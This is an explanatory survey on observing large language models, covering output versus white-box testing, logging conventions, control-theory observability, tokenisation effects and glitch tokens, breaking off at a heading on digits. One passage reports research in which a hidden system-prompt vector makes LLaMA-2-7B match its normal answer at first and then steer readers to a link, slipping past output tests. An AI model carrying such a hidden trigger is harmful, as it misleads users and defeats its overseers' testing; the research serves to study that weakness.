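# Open problems in observing large language models: tokenisation, attention and the limits of output testing

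## What a language model computes and what can be observed of it

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developer trains it on a very large body of writing, which sets the values of its weights, the millions or billions of numbers it computes with. Chatbots, coding agents and many automated services run on such models. People judge the models mostly by their answers. A company considering one, for example, sends it test questions and grades the replies before deciding whether to use it. The model produces each reply through a long computation. The developer could record every number in that computation, but nobody can fully explain what the numbers do.

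An output test, or black-box test, uses only a model's inputs and outputs. A white-box method uses the model's weights or the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. Which of these an outsider can use depends on what exists at each step of a request and who can access it.

### One prompt, step by step

This section uses the prompt "The capital of France is" and the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, as its example. Current models are far larger and differ in many details, but most follow the same order of steps.

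A fixed program called the tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are pieces of text that the model handles as single units. A token is often a word or part of one. Each token has a number in the vocabulary, a list of 50,257 entries. This prompt becomes five tokens.

For each token, the model looks up an embedding, a vector of 768 numbers, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The rest of the computation uses only the five resulting vectors, not the letters. These vectors are the starting values of the residual stream, the vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to.

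GPT-2 small has twelve layers, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part. The attention part moves information between positions. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026) describes how it computes, for each position, a weighted average of vectors from the sequence, with weights that depend on the vectors. The feed-forward part then works on each position separately. Both parts add their results to the residual stream. In models that generate text, attention at each position uses only that position and earlier ones, so in "The capital of France is", the vector at "France" can depend on "The capital of" but not on "is". One pass through the model produces one final vector per position, which is a function of the token there and the tokens before it. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) uses this property.

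A model's activations are the numbers it computes while processing a text. In this example, the residual stream, recorded once after each layer, contains 12 layers × 5 tokens × 768 dimensions = 46,080 activations, not counting those inside the attention and feed-forward parts.

From the final vector at the last position the model computes a score for every entry in the vocabulary. A formula then turns the scores z into probabilities:

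pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, which the caller can often set. Suppose three candidates have scores of 5, 3 and 1 and the rest have negligible probability. At T = 1 the three probabilities are about 87, 12 and 2 per cent. At T = 0.5 the first rises to about 98 per cent. The program draws one token according to these probabilities, or takes the most probable one (greedy decoding). The tokeniser then converts the token's number back into text, in this case " Paris". The program adds the new token to the other five and repeats the process until the model produces a special end token or reaches a length limit.

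Drawing the next token discards most of the information, because it reduces 50,257 scores to a single choice. A reader who sees " Paris" cannot tell whether its probability was 98 per cent or 40 per cent.

### Who can see which step

Most products also put a system prompt before the user's text. This prompt contains instructions from the company that runs the product, the model's developer, or both.

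| What exists | Person in a chat window | Company calling the model through an API | Developer, or anyone running the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's text and reply | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| System prompt | Usually not | Its own part | Yes |
| Tokens | No | Usually the counts | Yes |
| Residual stream and other activations | No | No | Yes |
| Scores for the next token | No | Sometimes, for a few top candidates | Yes |

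A company that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines has the access shown in the last column of the table. However, companies normally record much less than their access allows.

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that publishes standard formats for logs and measurements, is a good guide to normal practice. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* define what a program should record about each call to a model (a span is the record of one timed operation). The kind of operation and the name of the provider are always required. The model's name and the type of any error are required where they apply. The conventions also recommend other fields, including the temperature, the reason the model stopped and the numbers of input and output tokens. A record might include the operation "chat", a model name, a temperature of 0, 100 input tokens, 180 output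 tokens and the stop reason "stop".

Logs omit the text by default, so a company that follows the default may keep no copy of any answer. Prompts, replies, system instructions, and the arguments and results of tool calls (requests by the model to run another program, such as a weather lookup) are recorded only if the company opts in. This is because the content is often large and likely to include personal data, and regulations may restrict who can store or read it. Where volume or privacy is a concern in production, the conventions recommend keeping the text in separate storage, under its own access controls, with only a reference in the log.

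The full list of fields in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* includes the time until the first piece of a reply arrives, the documents that a search step retrieved, the number of tokens used for written reasoning, and the score that an evaluator gave the reply, with "pass" and "fail" among the example labels. The format can therefore record the result of an output test, but it has no field for anything that happened inside the model, such as an activation, an attention weight or the probability of a token. The conventions are still in development and have moved to a separate repository, so the list may change.

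*AI Observability for Large Language Model Systems* (Sisodia, 2026) sorts monitoring into five layers: model internals, the model's stated confidence, behaviour (replies, written reasoning, tool calls), operations, and the underlying hardware. Reading the internals requires white-box access, but monitoring behaviour requires only the text and actions, and a second model can do it. Each layer catches failures that the others miss. For example, fragmented memory on a graphics processor can make a service drop requests while it still passes its health checks, and a server that is working properly can return a fluent but false answer. Sisodia found no existing system that connects the signals across layers.

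### Two meanings of observability

Software engineers call this kind of record-keeping observability. Phillip Carter, a product manager at the monitoring company Honeycomb, explained on SE Radio, a software engineering podcast, that it means being able to find out what a live system is doing, where a problem arises and, if possible, why, without changing the system or reproducing the fault on a developer's own machine. Carter thinks language models need this more than ordinary software does, because users can type anything into a text box, so no test suite can cover every input, and the same input can produce different outputs. The remedy is to record the user's input, each decision about which background material to fetch, the raw output, and what the program did with it. If the program fetched the wrong document, the model may have done as well as anyone could with it, and engineers can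 see this in the log. These records make the application observable, but Carter still describes the model itself as a black box.

Carter also mentions an academic definition of observability from control theory, understanding the state of a system without having to change it, but finds it less helpful for developers. This paraphrase omits the demanding part of the definition, which is that the system's outputs, together with its known inputs and equations, must be enough to work out its internal state. A system and its sensors either meet this condition or don't, and better logging of the same outputs cannot change that. According to an IEEE overview, Rudolf Kalman introduced the concept in 1960 as the counterpart of controllability, which concerns whether inputs can steer a system into any desired state. Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, then showed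 that the relation between inputs and outputs determines only the part of a linear system that is both observable and controllable, and leaves the rest almost entirely undetermined.

A system with two internal numbers is enough to see how this happens. Let the state be x = (x₁, x₂), let it change at each step by x(t+1) = A x(t), and let a sensor report y(t) = C x(t), with

A = diag(0.9, 0.5) and C = [1 0].

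The first number shrinks by a tenth at every step, the second by half, and the sensor reports only the first. Start at (10, 4) and the readings are 10, 9, 8.1, 7.29 and so on. Start at (10, −300) and the readings are the same, for ever. The general test stacks C on top of CA to form the observability matrix:

C = [1 0]
CA = [0.9 0]

The second row is a multiple of the first, so the matrix has rank 1, but determining a two-number state requires rank 2. Further rows are also multiples of the first (CA² is [0.81 0]), so later readings add no information about the state beyond what the first provides. Gilbert (1963) writes that such a system has modes of behaviour "which cannot be ascertained from measurement of the available outputs".

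A different sensor would make the full state observable. With C = [1 1], the rows of the observability matrix are [1 1] and [0.9 0.5], so its rank is 2 and the state can be recovered from two readings, using x₁ = (y(1) − 0.5 y(0)) / 0.4 and x₂ = y(0) − x₁. For example, the readings y(0) = 14 and y(1) = 11 give the original values, x₁ = 10 and x₂ = 4.

The hidden number in the example never affects the output, so a person who cares only about the output can ignore it. Because the system is linear with two state variables, any two starting points that give the same first two readings also give the same readings from then on.

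### Whether language models are observable

Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2025) apply Kalman's concept of observability to language models in *Observability of Latent States in Generative AI Models*. The work began with a joke about whether such models can have feelings, and the 2024 preprint was titled *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*.

A language model can be treated as a system whose state is its context window, the last c tokens. At each step the newest token enters the window and the oldest drops out. A first theorem is that an observer can reconstruct the last t tokens of the window after t steps, and the whole window after c steps, because the model has just output those tokens and the observer has read them. An observer who also has the full prompt knows the window from the beginning, so the system is observable. The activations are then determined too, because they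 are a fixed function of the window.

The theorem is correct and close to trivial, but it is easy to overinterpret. The abstract calls current models observable without qualification, while the theorem recovers the starting state only for someone who can see the whole context. Computing the activations from the context window also requires the model's weights, which an API customer does not have. Even someone with both the window and the weights gets only a very long list of numbers, with no explanation of what they do.

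The guarantee also depends on the model feeding tokens back to itself. Liu and colleagues prove that if it feeds back a vector of continuous values instead, observability can fail completely. They construct a case in which every starting state gives the same constant output. This proves that some models of this kind are unobservable, but not how many.

Ordinary models lose observability when the system prompt is hidden. The experiments used GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B, a model from Meta with seven billion weights. The basic set-up placed one of 100 possible single-token system prompts before sentences from a collection of film reviews. The models then wrote up to 100 tokens with greedy decoding, and the experiments measured the size of the largest group of internal trajectories (sequences of activations) that produced identical text. Other runs replaced the system token with a vector that corresponds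 to no word, or revealed the system prompt and hid a setting that controls how much of the model's last output feeds back into it.

| Hidden from the user | GPT-2 | LLaMA-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| One-token system prompt | 35% | 20% |
| System prompt in the form of a vector | 70% | 15% |
| Memory setting | 80% | 30% |

About 35 of the 100 system prompts could lead GPT-2 to the same 100 tokens of output, although its activations differed in every case. With an optimised user prompt and 1,000 candidate system tokens, the largest group with the same output in GPT-2 fell to 1 per cent, or around ten candidates. Whether a better prompt could reduce this group to one is an open problem.

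These figures are best taken as proof that the effect exists in real models, since it is hard to say how far they carry over to current products. Greedy decoding hides any difference in probability that doesn't change the top token, so a caller who received the probabilities, or drew many samples, should be able to tell more of the prompts apart. Real system prompts, which run to hundreds or thousands of tokens, change behaviour more than a single token does, but there are also vastly more of them. *GenCtrl* (2026), a toolkit for measuring how far users can control generative models, criticises theoretical work in this area for often resting on impractical assumptions, and cites earlier papers by two of the same researchers.

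The most worrying result is that a language model's altered output can match its normal output for a while and then diverge. In the two-state system, agreement on two readings guarantees permanent agreement, but no similarly short test gives that guarantee for a language model. Liu and colleagues demonstrated this by searching for a system-prompt vector that would cause such a delayed divergence. When asked whether large language models are dangerous, LLaMA-2-7B gave the same harmless opening with and without the vector. The normal version then discussed language tasks, while the altered one invited the reader to visit "seemingly-harmless-link.com". Testing only the opening would not have revealed the difference. The search took under ten minutes on consumer graphics cards and did not change the model's weights.

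The developer can use the model's activations to find out what input it received, which often can't be determined from the reply alone. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that different input texts give different activations in transformers, the family of models described here. The proof holds under certain conditions, which GPT-2 meets. They also ran billions of comparisons on six models without finding two inputs that gave the same activations, and wrote an algorithm that recovers the exact input from the activations, including any hidden system prompt.

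Researchers use tools such as probes and steering to study a model's computation, because recovering the input is far from enough to understand it. *The Probe Paradigm* describes probes as shallow classifiers for concepts that people can interpret. Researchers train them to detect a property from activations, such as whether a statement is true. Steering means adding a vector to the activations, while the model runs, to change its behaviour. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, and steering gives some evidence about whether the model uses it.

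## How text is split into tokens and how the split changes probabilities

The tokeniser is the only step in a request that people can read in full. It is a fixed list of rules, so anyone who has the list can work out by hand how it splits a given text. How the split changes the model's probabilities is much harder to work out, and researchers have measured only parts of this effect.

### Byte-pair encoding

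Most current models use byte-pair encoding (BPE). It builds a vocabulary by counting which neighbouring pieces of text occur together most often. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces BPE to a 1994 data-compression method that researchers proposed for language processing in 2016.

An example corpus of 14 words contains "sand" five times, "hand" four times, "sat" three times and "an" twice. The vocabulary starts with the six letters in these words. BPE counts every pair of neighbouring tokens, merges the most frequent pair into a new token throughout the corpus, and counts again.

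| Round | Most frequent pair | Count | New token | Words afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a + n | 11 | an | s/an/d, h/an/d, s/a/t, an |
| 2 | an + d | 9 | and | s/and, h/and, s/a/t, an |
| 3 | s + and | 5 | sand | sand, h/and, s/a/t, an |

The developer chooses when to stop. Stopping here leaves nine tokens: the six letters, "an", "and" and "sand".

To encode a new word, the tokeniser splits it into letters and applies the merges in the same order. "Stand" starts as s/t/a/n/d. The first merge gives s/t/an/d and the second gives s/t/and. The third merge, which joins "s" and "and", does not apply because a "t" separates them, so the word becomes three tokens. This is its canonical tokenisation, the one split that the tokeniser produces.

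BPE applies merges in a set order, so it does not always produce the fewest tokens. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Thinging" in GPT-2. The model's vocabulary contains both "Th" and "inging", but its tokeniser splits the word into three tokens, T/hing/ing.

Tokenisers in real products usually start from bytes, the units in which computers store text, so that they can encode any character. Before merging bytes into tokens, they cut the text into chunks, mostly at spaces, and no token can span two chunks. The space normally goes with the word that follows it, which is why " Paris" in the earlier example was a single token, space included.

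### One string, many splits

The nine-token vocabulary allows four splits of "sand": the single token, s/and, s/an/d and s/a/n/d. A language model assigns a probability to each of these sequences, and all four produce the same text. The probability of the text is therefore the sum:

P("sand") = P(sand) + P(s/and) + P(s/an/d) + P(s/a/n/d)

In general, for a text x,

P(x) = Σ P(v₁) · P(v₂ | v₁) · … · P(vₙ | v₁ … vₙ₋₁),

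where the sum runs over every token sequence v₁ … vₙ that spells x. In practice, people who need the probability of a text almost always score the canonical split and ignore the rest.

Training uses only canonical splits, so a perfect model would give all other splits probability zero. Real models don't, because the formula that turns scores into probabilities gives every token in the vocabulary a probability above zero. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (Geh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports 52 splits of the word "Tokens" with Llama 2's vocabulary, and more than 10²⁶⁷ splits of the paper's own abstract. It also proves that computing the exact sum of the probabilities of all of a text's splits is #P-hard. No efficient method is known for such problems, and finding one would solve a large class of very hard counting problems.

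Researchers instead estimate the sum from a few dozen randomly drawn splits. They divide the model's probability for each split by the chance of drawing it, then average the results. In *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations*, Cao and Rimell (2021) argued that this sum represents a model's ability better than the canonical split alone. They found almost no difference for text like the training data. For unfamiliar text, such as scientific preprints, using the sum lowered perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, by 0.9 to 1.9 per cent.

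Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, repeated the comparison with GPT-2 and a multilingual model, BLOOM. They measured bits per character, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of a text's probability, divided by the number of characters. For GPT-2, summing over possible splits gave fewer bits per character than using the canonical split alone, by 0.3 per cent on news, 0.45 per cent on Wikipedia, 1.6 per cent on Twitter posts and 2 per cent on transcribed speeches. For BLOOM, the difference was 0.1 per cent in French and 1.3 per cent in Basque. Long, rare words seem to cause much of the difference. In Wikipedia text, GPT-2 put more than 99.9 per cent of the probability on the canonical split for nine words in ten, but less than half for words such as "temnospondyls".

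These gaps are small enough to ignore when comparing average scores, but they add up over a long text. The gap on transcribed speeches was 0.0204 bits per character, or about 20 bits over 1,000 characters, so the canonical split understates the probability of a passage that long by a factor of about a million.

For a few words, another split is more likely than the canonical one. Geh and colleagues found that in Google's Gemma model, the canonical split of " tongueless", tong/uel/ess, had 47 per cent of the word's probability, while tongue/less had 52 per cent. For the invented word "Hypnopaturist", the canonical split had 0.04 per cent and another split had 99.5 per cent.

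Studies appear to disagree about whether non-canonical splits matter. Chirkova and colleagues found their share negligible, while Geh and colleagues found that the longer a model writes, the less likely its output is to be canonical throughout. Most of the non-canonical outputs were in code or in languages other than English. Vieira and colleagues removed all non-canonical sequences and rescaled the remaining probabilities, which improves the score of every text by −log₂ Z bits, where Z is the chance that a text the model writes is canonical from start to finish. The improvement was 1.9 bits for the smallest GPT-2 and 1.4 bits for Llama 3.1 8B, so Z was only about 27 and 38 per cent respectively.

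Both findings can be true. The chance of leaving the canonical split is tiny at any one token, but it accumulates over a text of several hundred tokens, and a single departure makes the whole sequence non-canonical. Someone scoring an existing text can usually rely on the canonical split, because removing the others lowered the average loss of these models by less than 1 per cent. However, tokenising the text of a model's own output again will often give a different sequence from the one the model produced.

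### When a prompt ends inside a token

The choice of split causes much larger errors at the end of a prompt. Suppose that all text consists of the letters a and b in random order, each equally likely at every position. The vocabulary is a, b and ab, and the tokeniser always merges "a" followed by "b". A model that has learned the resulting token sequences perfectly gives these probabilities:

| Previous token | Next token a | Next token b | Next token ab |
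|---|---|---|---|
| None, b or ab | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| a | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Token a is never followed by token b in training, because the tokeniser merges the two into a single token. When a user types "a" and asks for the next letter, the program encodes the prompt as token a. The model then gives b a probability of 0, although the true probability is 0.5.

Every number in the table is correct, so better training would not help. The error comes from ending the prompt with token a. This puts a token boundary after the letter, and in the training data a boundary there means that the next letter is not b. The correct probability can still be calculated from the table. A text that begins with the letter a starts with either token a (0.25) or token ab (0.25), so the chance that b comes next is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5.

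The same thing happens in ordinary English. Hayase and colleagues gave OLMo 2 1B, an open model, the prompt "Hello wor". The tokeniser never splits " world" into " wor" and "ld", because " world" is a single token. The model gave "ld" a probability of about 0.0005, roughly 60 times lower than the 0.03 it gave " world" after "Hello" alone.

Guides to prompting warn against ending a prompt with a space. In the prompt "The capital of France is ", the final space becomes its own token. The usual next token, " Paris", already includes a space, so to answer correctly the model has to produce "Paris" without one, directly after a lone space. The tokeniser would almost never have split the text that way in the training data.

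English speakers can mostly avoid the problem by ending a prompt with a complete word and no space. Chat products avoid it too, because they put a special token between the user's message and the reply. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are you going to finish that?*, looked for natural prompts where neither protection works. Chinese has no spaces between words, and in seven tokenisers between 14 and 25 per cent of Chinese word boundaries fell inside a token. In German compounds the figure ranged from 3 to 38 per cent. In six of the seven tokenisers, at least half of the punctuation marks in code ended inside a token. For example, "():" is often one token, so a programmer who stops after "()" has ended the prompt inside a token.

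Xu and colleagues then asked models to repeat a sentence and supplied the first part of the repetition. Qwen3-32B, a model from Alibaba, got at least 88 per cent right when the supplied part ended on a token boundary, but between 5 and 16 per cent when it ended at a complete word that was only part of a token. In the second case, models often added a space, skipped a character or chose a different word with a similar meaning. A reader who saw only these answers would probably conclude that the model was bad at copying.

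Larger models did no better, and often did worse. Xu and colleagues suggest that larger models fit the tokeniser more closely, which makes the problem worse. This agrees with the two-letter example, where the perfect model gives the correct letter a probability of zero.

### Remedies and their costs

Token healing, the simplest repair, removes the last token of the prompt and lets the model continue from there, but allows only tokens that match the removed text. This gives the right answer in the two-letter example. It can fail when one token is the wrong amount to remove, as in the German results.

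ByteSampler, the method of Hayase and colleagues, goes back as far as necessary. It lists every canonical token sequence that covers the prompt, allowing only the last token to run past the end. It then adds up the model's probability for each sequence, draws one in proportion, and continues from there in the normal way. For the prompt "a" the list is a and ab, exactly the two cases in the calculation above. Xu and colleagues compared both methods on Qwen3-32B:

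| Prompt | Chinese | German | Code | Extra passes through the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ends inside a token | 15% | 16% | 5% | 0 |
| Shortened to a token boundary | 94% | 89% | 88% | 0 |
| Token healing | 99% | 83% | 94% | 0 |
| ByteSampler | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.65 to 1.17 |

The extra passes are needed only at the start of a reply. On Llama 3.1 8B, a 512-byte completion took 2.84 seconds with ByteSampler and 2.85 without it. Generating the whole reply one byte at a time, which is useful for combining models with different tokenisers, took 13.7 seconds.

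Exact methods differ enormously in how much computation they need. Hayase and colleagues calculated that the method in *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) would need to process about 2 × 10³⁰ tokens for an average 100-character prompt, against 24 for ByteSampler. Another exact method, published in 2025, needs only about 26 if it reuses stored results, but it works with a different family of tokenisers. ByteSampler keeps computation low by leaving out non-canonical sequences, so it is exact only if their probability is ignored. Ignoring it seems safe for OLMo 2, since masking these sequences changed the loss by less than 0.03 per cent.

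ByteSampler does not yet support some tokenisers, including Gemma's. It also requires the model's probabilities for many candidate tokens, so most API customers depend on the provider to apply it.

Developers can also change how a model is trained. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, was trained with some tokens made of several punctuation marks randomly split, so that it would learn to continue text that stops partway through one. Its developers published no experiment that isolates the effect. Random splitting increases the number of tokens in a text and may spread the probability of a string over more splits, so Xu and colleagues recommend fixing the prompt instead of changing the training.

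### The effect of being in the vocabulary

ByteSampler repairs the end of the prompt, but a string's probability also depends on whether the vocabulary has a token for it. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, measured how much probability a string gains from being a single token. They call this tokenisation bias. (Some other papers use the same term for the prompt-boundary problem.)

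Comparing strings that have their own token with strings that don't fails to isolate the effect of tokenisation. "Hello" is in most vocabularies and "appoggiatura" is not, but a model would predict "hello" more easily in any case, because it is far more common. Training a second model without the token for "hello" would be a fairer test, but repeating that for thousands of strings would take too much computation.

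BPE adds tokens one at a time, and Lesci and colleagues used the resulting order. They built a vocabulary of 320,000 entries and kept the first 32,000. The strings ranked just above and just below this cutoff are almost equally common, and the cutoff is an arbitrary round number. The main difference is that the strings below it are split into two or more tokens instead of being kept as one. Social scientists call a comparison across this kind of cutoff a regression discontinuity design.

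They trained a small model of 57 million weights, not counting its embeddings, and recorded the average log-probability it gave each string in documents held back from training. For strings in a window of 5,000 around the cutoff, they then fitted

average log-probability = α + β · (rank / 1000) + ψ · W,

where W is 1 for strings in the vocabulary and 0 for the others. The β term absorbs the gradual change with rank. What remains is ψ, the sudden jump at the cutoff, which is the estimate of the bias.

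Strings just inside the vocabulary had an average log-probability of −7.72 (roughly 1 in 2,250), and strings just outside had −10.60 (about 1 in 40,000). Being a single token therefore made a string about 17 times more probable, a difference of 2.88 nats (units of the natural logarithm). Strings in the vocabulary also had more stable probabilities across contexts. WordPiece, a tokeniser that chooses its merges differently, gave a similar difference of 2.51 nats.

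Lesci and colleagues proved that the effect is zero for a perfect model, whatever the tokeniser. They also showed that in an untrained model that treats all tokens as equally likely, the effect is at least about log |V|, where |V| is the size of the vocabulary, because each extra token multiplies the text's probability by 1/|V|. For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, that is 10.4 nats. During training, the effect fell sharply in the first 2,000 steps and then slowly rose until training ended at step 50,000, although one would expect it to fall steadily towards zero.

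Larger models had less bias, but only up to a point. The bias was about 1 nat, a factor of 2.7 in probability, in a model with 850 million weights and nearly the same in one with 340 million, and it did not decline in either model as training went on. The bias was smaller with a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens than with one of 32,000, perhaps because strings near the smaller cutoff are more common and so appear more often in training. Increasing the vocabulary from 32,000 to 128,000 made little difference.

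Even a bias of 1 nat is enough to affect which word a model writes. Suppose two words fit a sentence equally well, but one is a single token and the other narrowly missed inclusion in the vocabulary, so it is split into several. If the bias is the only difference between them, the model will write the first about 73 per cent of the time. With a bias of 2.88 nats, it will do so about 95 per cent of the time. A reader could not tell why from the text. Lesci and colleagues suggest that the same effect may disadvantage languages whose words tokenisers split into more tokens.

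The design is convincing for the strings and models it covers. The estimate was stable once the window included at least 1,000 strings on each side, and more flexible curves gave similar results. However, the estimate is an average for strings near the cutoff, which are fairly rare. Most of the models were small and trained on English, and even the largest is tiny by 2026 standards. Outsiders can't repeat the measurement on most released models because developers rarely publish which tokens would have been added to the vocabulary next. It is also unclear why the bias grows during training.

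### Models without a fixed tokeniser

A byte-level model reads and writes single bytes, which have 256 possible values. Every text then has exactly one sequence, so computing its probability does not require summing over different splits, and a prompt cannot end inside a token. The model also has no vocabulary of multi-byte strings. But its sequences are longer. English text averages about 4.5 characters per token for OLMo 2, so the same text takes about 4.5 times as many steps in bytes.

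Recent designs reduce the computation that byte-level models need by grouping bytes into larger chunks inside the model. *SOMBRERO* (2026), a paper on measuring and steering the boundaries between chunks, describes these designs as differing mainly in how they place the boundaries. BLT bases them on how uncertain a separate, small byte-level model is about the next byte. FLEXITOKENS learns boundaries that can adapt when the type of text changes. H-Net learns its boundaries together with the rest of the model. Bolmo trains a byte-level version of an existing token-based model to imitate the original.

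*Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025) introduced H-Net and reports that even its simplest version performed better than standard tokenised models. Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama (2025) adapted the design to Persian, where words take many bytes, in *H-Net++*. Their model needed 12 per cent fewer bits per byte than a GPT-2 model that uses BPE, scored 5.4 points higher on a set of Persian language tasks, and was 53 per cent more robust to errors in an invisible character that Persian uses inside words.

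The figure for bits per byte is weaker evidence than the other two. Many researchers use this measure because it is supposed to be fair to all tokenisers, but Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, showed that it isn't. For a model that has learned nothing and treats all tokens as equally likely,

bits per byte = (tokens per byte) × log₂ |V|.

An untrained byte-level model scores 1 × 8 = 8 bits per byte. An untrained model with 24,000 tokens that average four bytes each scores 0.25 × 14.6, or about 3.6, even though neither model has learned anything. Among trained models, the measure was a poor guide to ability. Across 85 tokenisers used with the same network and documents, its correlation with benchmark scores ranged from +0.02 for grammar to −0.30 for mathematics. A strong negative correlation would mean that models with fewer bits per byte tend to give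 better answers. Schaeffer and Koyejo also proved that no alternative measure can have all the properties one would want, including the same score for all untrained models.

Learned boundaries are harder to explain than BPE's. Anyone with the merge list can see why "stand" becomes s/t/and. In H-Net, the boundaries depend on the model's weights and the surrounding text, so finding them requires white-box access, and even then there is no list of rules to explain them. Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama compared their model's chunks with the units of meaning that linguists mark in Persian words. The boundaries matched with an F1 score of 73.8 per cent, where missed and surplus boundaries both lower the score and 100 per cent is a perfect match. That is a good result for a model that nobody had taught Persian grammar, but many boundaries remain unexplained.

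It is also hard to tell whether such models are biased towards strings that fall into one chunk, because the method of Lesci and colleagues needs a ranked vocabulary with a cutoff, and these models have neither. Bolmo learns by imitating a model trained on tokens, so it could copy that model's tokenisation bias along with its abilities.

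## Errors that come from tokens, and why they are hard to see in the text

Most models in use still have a fixed vocabulary of tokens. When that vocabulary causes an error, the user sees an ordinary mistake, such as a wrong sum or a misspelt name, and nothing in the reply points to the tokeniser. The same text, encoded as different tokens, can produce a correct answer.

### Undertrained tokens

A developer usually builds the tokeniser before training the model, and often from different data. A string that is common in the tokeniser's data gets its own token even if the model's training data hardly contains it. Training then almost never adjusts that token's embedding, so the model learns very little about it. Researchers call such tokens undertrained. The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", an entry in GPT-2's vocabulary. "Glitch token" is a looser name for any token that causes abnormal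 output from a model.

Byte-pair encoding also produces undertrained tokens because it keeps the intermediate steps of its merges. GPT-2's vocabulary contains " TheNitromeFan", a username, and " TheNitrome", an intermediate step in building it. Text with the full name uses the longer token, so the shorter one is almost never used.

*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) showed how to find these tokens from a model's weights. Many models have one set of vectors for reading tokens and another for scoring the next token. If a token never appears in training, its reading vector changes only through weight decay, a common training rule that shrinks weights slightly at every step. The vector therefore shrinks towards zero, or keeps its small starting value if there is no weight decay. An unusually short reading vector suggests that the token rarely or never appeared in training.

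Other models use a single set of vectors for both purposes. These vectors change at every step, because the model scores every token each time. Training keeps lowering the scores of tokens that are never the right answer, which pushes all their vectors in roughly the same direction. Land and Bartolo averaged the vectors of tokens known to be unused, which gives a reference vector u, and compared every token's vector e with it:

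distance = 1 − (e · u) / (‖e‖ ‖u‖)

A distance of 0 means that the two vectors point the same way, so the tokens with the smallest distances are the most suspicious.

Finally, Land and Bartolo shortlisted the most suspicious 2 per cent of each vocabulary and tested these tokens with repetitive prompts that make a normal token very likely to come next. They counted a token as confirmed if its probability stayed below 1 per cent for every prompt. For one version of OLMo, they ran this check on the whole vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and confirmed 191, of which 175 were among the 993 on the shortlist.

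Confirmed tokens typically made up between 0.1 and 1 per cent of a vocabulary. Apart from vocabulary size, the main cause seems to be a mismatch between the tokeniser's training data and the model's. GPT-J, which used GPT-2's tokeniser but was trained on different data, had 200 confirmed tokens, compared with 49 in a medium-sized GPT-2. GPT-NeoX, whose tokeniser and model were trained on the same dataset, had 10. A single document can create such tokens. Several Swiss German words entered the vocabulary of the code model StarCoder2 through one file of solutions to a word game.

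Ordinary test prompts rarely contain undertrained tokens. Suppose a vocabulary has 1,000 of them and each appears once in a billion tokens of normal text. A test set of 10,000 prompts with 200 tokens each has two million tokens, about two of them undertrained. If the model failed both times, its score would fall by 0.02 percentage points. But a company whose product name or database field is one of these tokens would meet the problem in every request.

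Later scans have found suspicious tokens in newer vocabularies. Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, computed a score from the output weights of gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, and used it to identify, without running the model, a glitch token that Chinese, Japanese and Korean users had already widely reported. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, asked ten models, including Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4, to repeat every entry in their vocabularies, spell it and count its characters. They turned written reasoning off for the Qwen models.

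| Scan | What counts as a problem | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Land and Bartolo | Probability below 1% in every repetitive prompt | Typically 0.1–1% |
| Tang and colleagues | Fails to repeat the token exactly | 6.8–9.6% |
| Tang and colleagues | Fails to repeat it, spell it or count its characters | 11.9–19.5% |

Each definition is broader than the one before, so the rising percentages don't show that vocabularies are getting worse. A model may still miscount the letters in a token that appeared many times in its training data.

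The clearest failures in widely used products come from the vocabulary that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, classed 773 of its Chinese tokens as polluted, mostly phrases from gambling and pornography websites. These make up 46.6 per cent of its Chinese tokens with more than two characters. GPT-4.1 could repeat 51.7 per cent of the polluted tokens, compared with 96.7 per cent of normal Chinese ones. GPT-4 Turbo, whose older vocabulary lacks these entries, repeated all of them. GPT-5 and gpt-oss use the newer vocabulary, which has 201,088 tokens according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss* model card, including some added for gpt-oss's chat format.

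Finke (2025), in *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, asked GPT-5 to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population". It replied with a Malayalam word that apparently means "people". The reply was wrong but close in meaning, so the model had evidently learned something about the token. Finke also found about 936 very short vectors in gpt-oss, but these belonged to reserved tokens and a few bytes, not to words like this one. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the polluted phrases appear in the first stage of training and are missing from later ones. If so, a search for tokens that training never touched would miss them. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchMiner*, instead search by behaviour for tokens that leave the model most uncertain about what to write next.

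A bizarre reply by itself is weak evidence of a bad token. In *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (2026), a user reports that the prompt "see the below", followed by a dash, made Claude write very strange answers. The user first suspected that other people's prompts were leaking, but now thinks the model was continuing what looked like an unfinished message.

Developers can reduce the number of undertrained tokens when they build the vocabulary. *MUTANT* (2025), a paper on tokenisers for several languages, compares two vocabularies that share their first 90 per cent. One fills the rest with multi-word entries and the other with more pieces of words. The multi-word version had far fewer suspected undertrained tokens.

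### Digits

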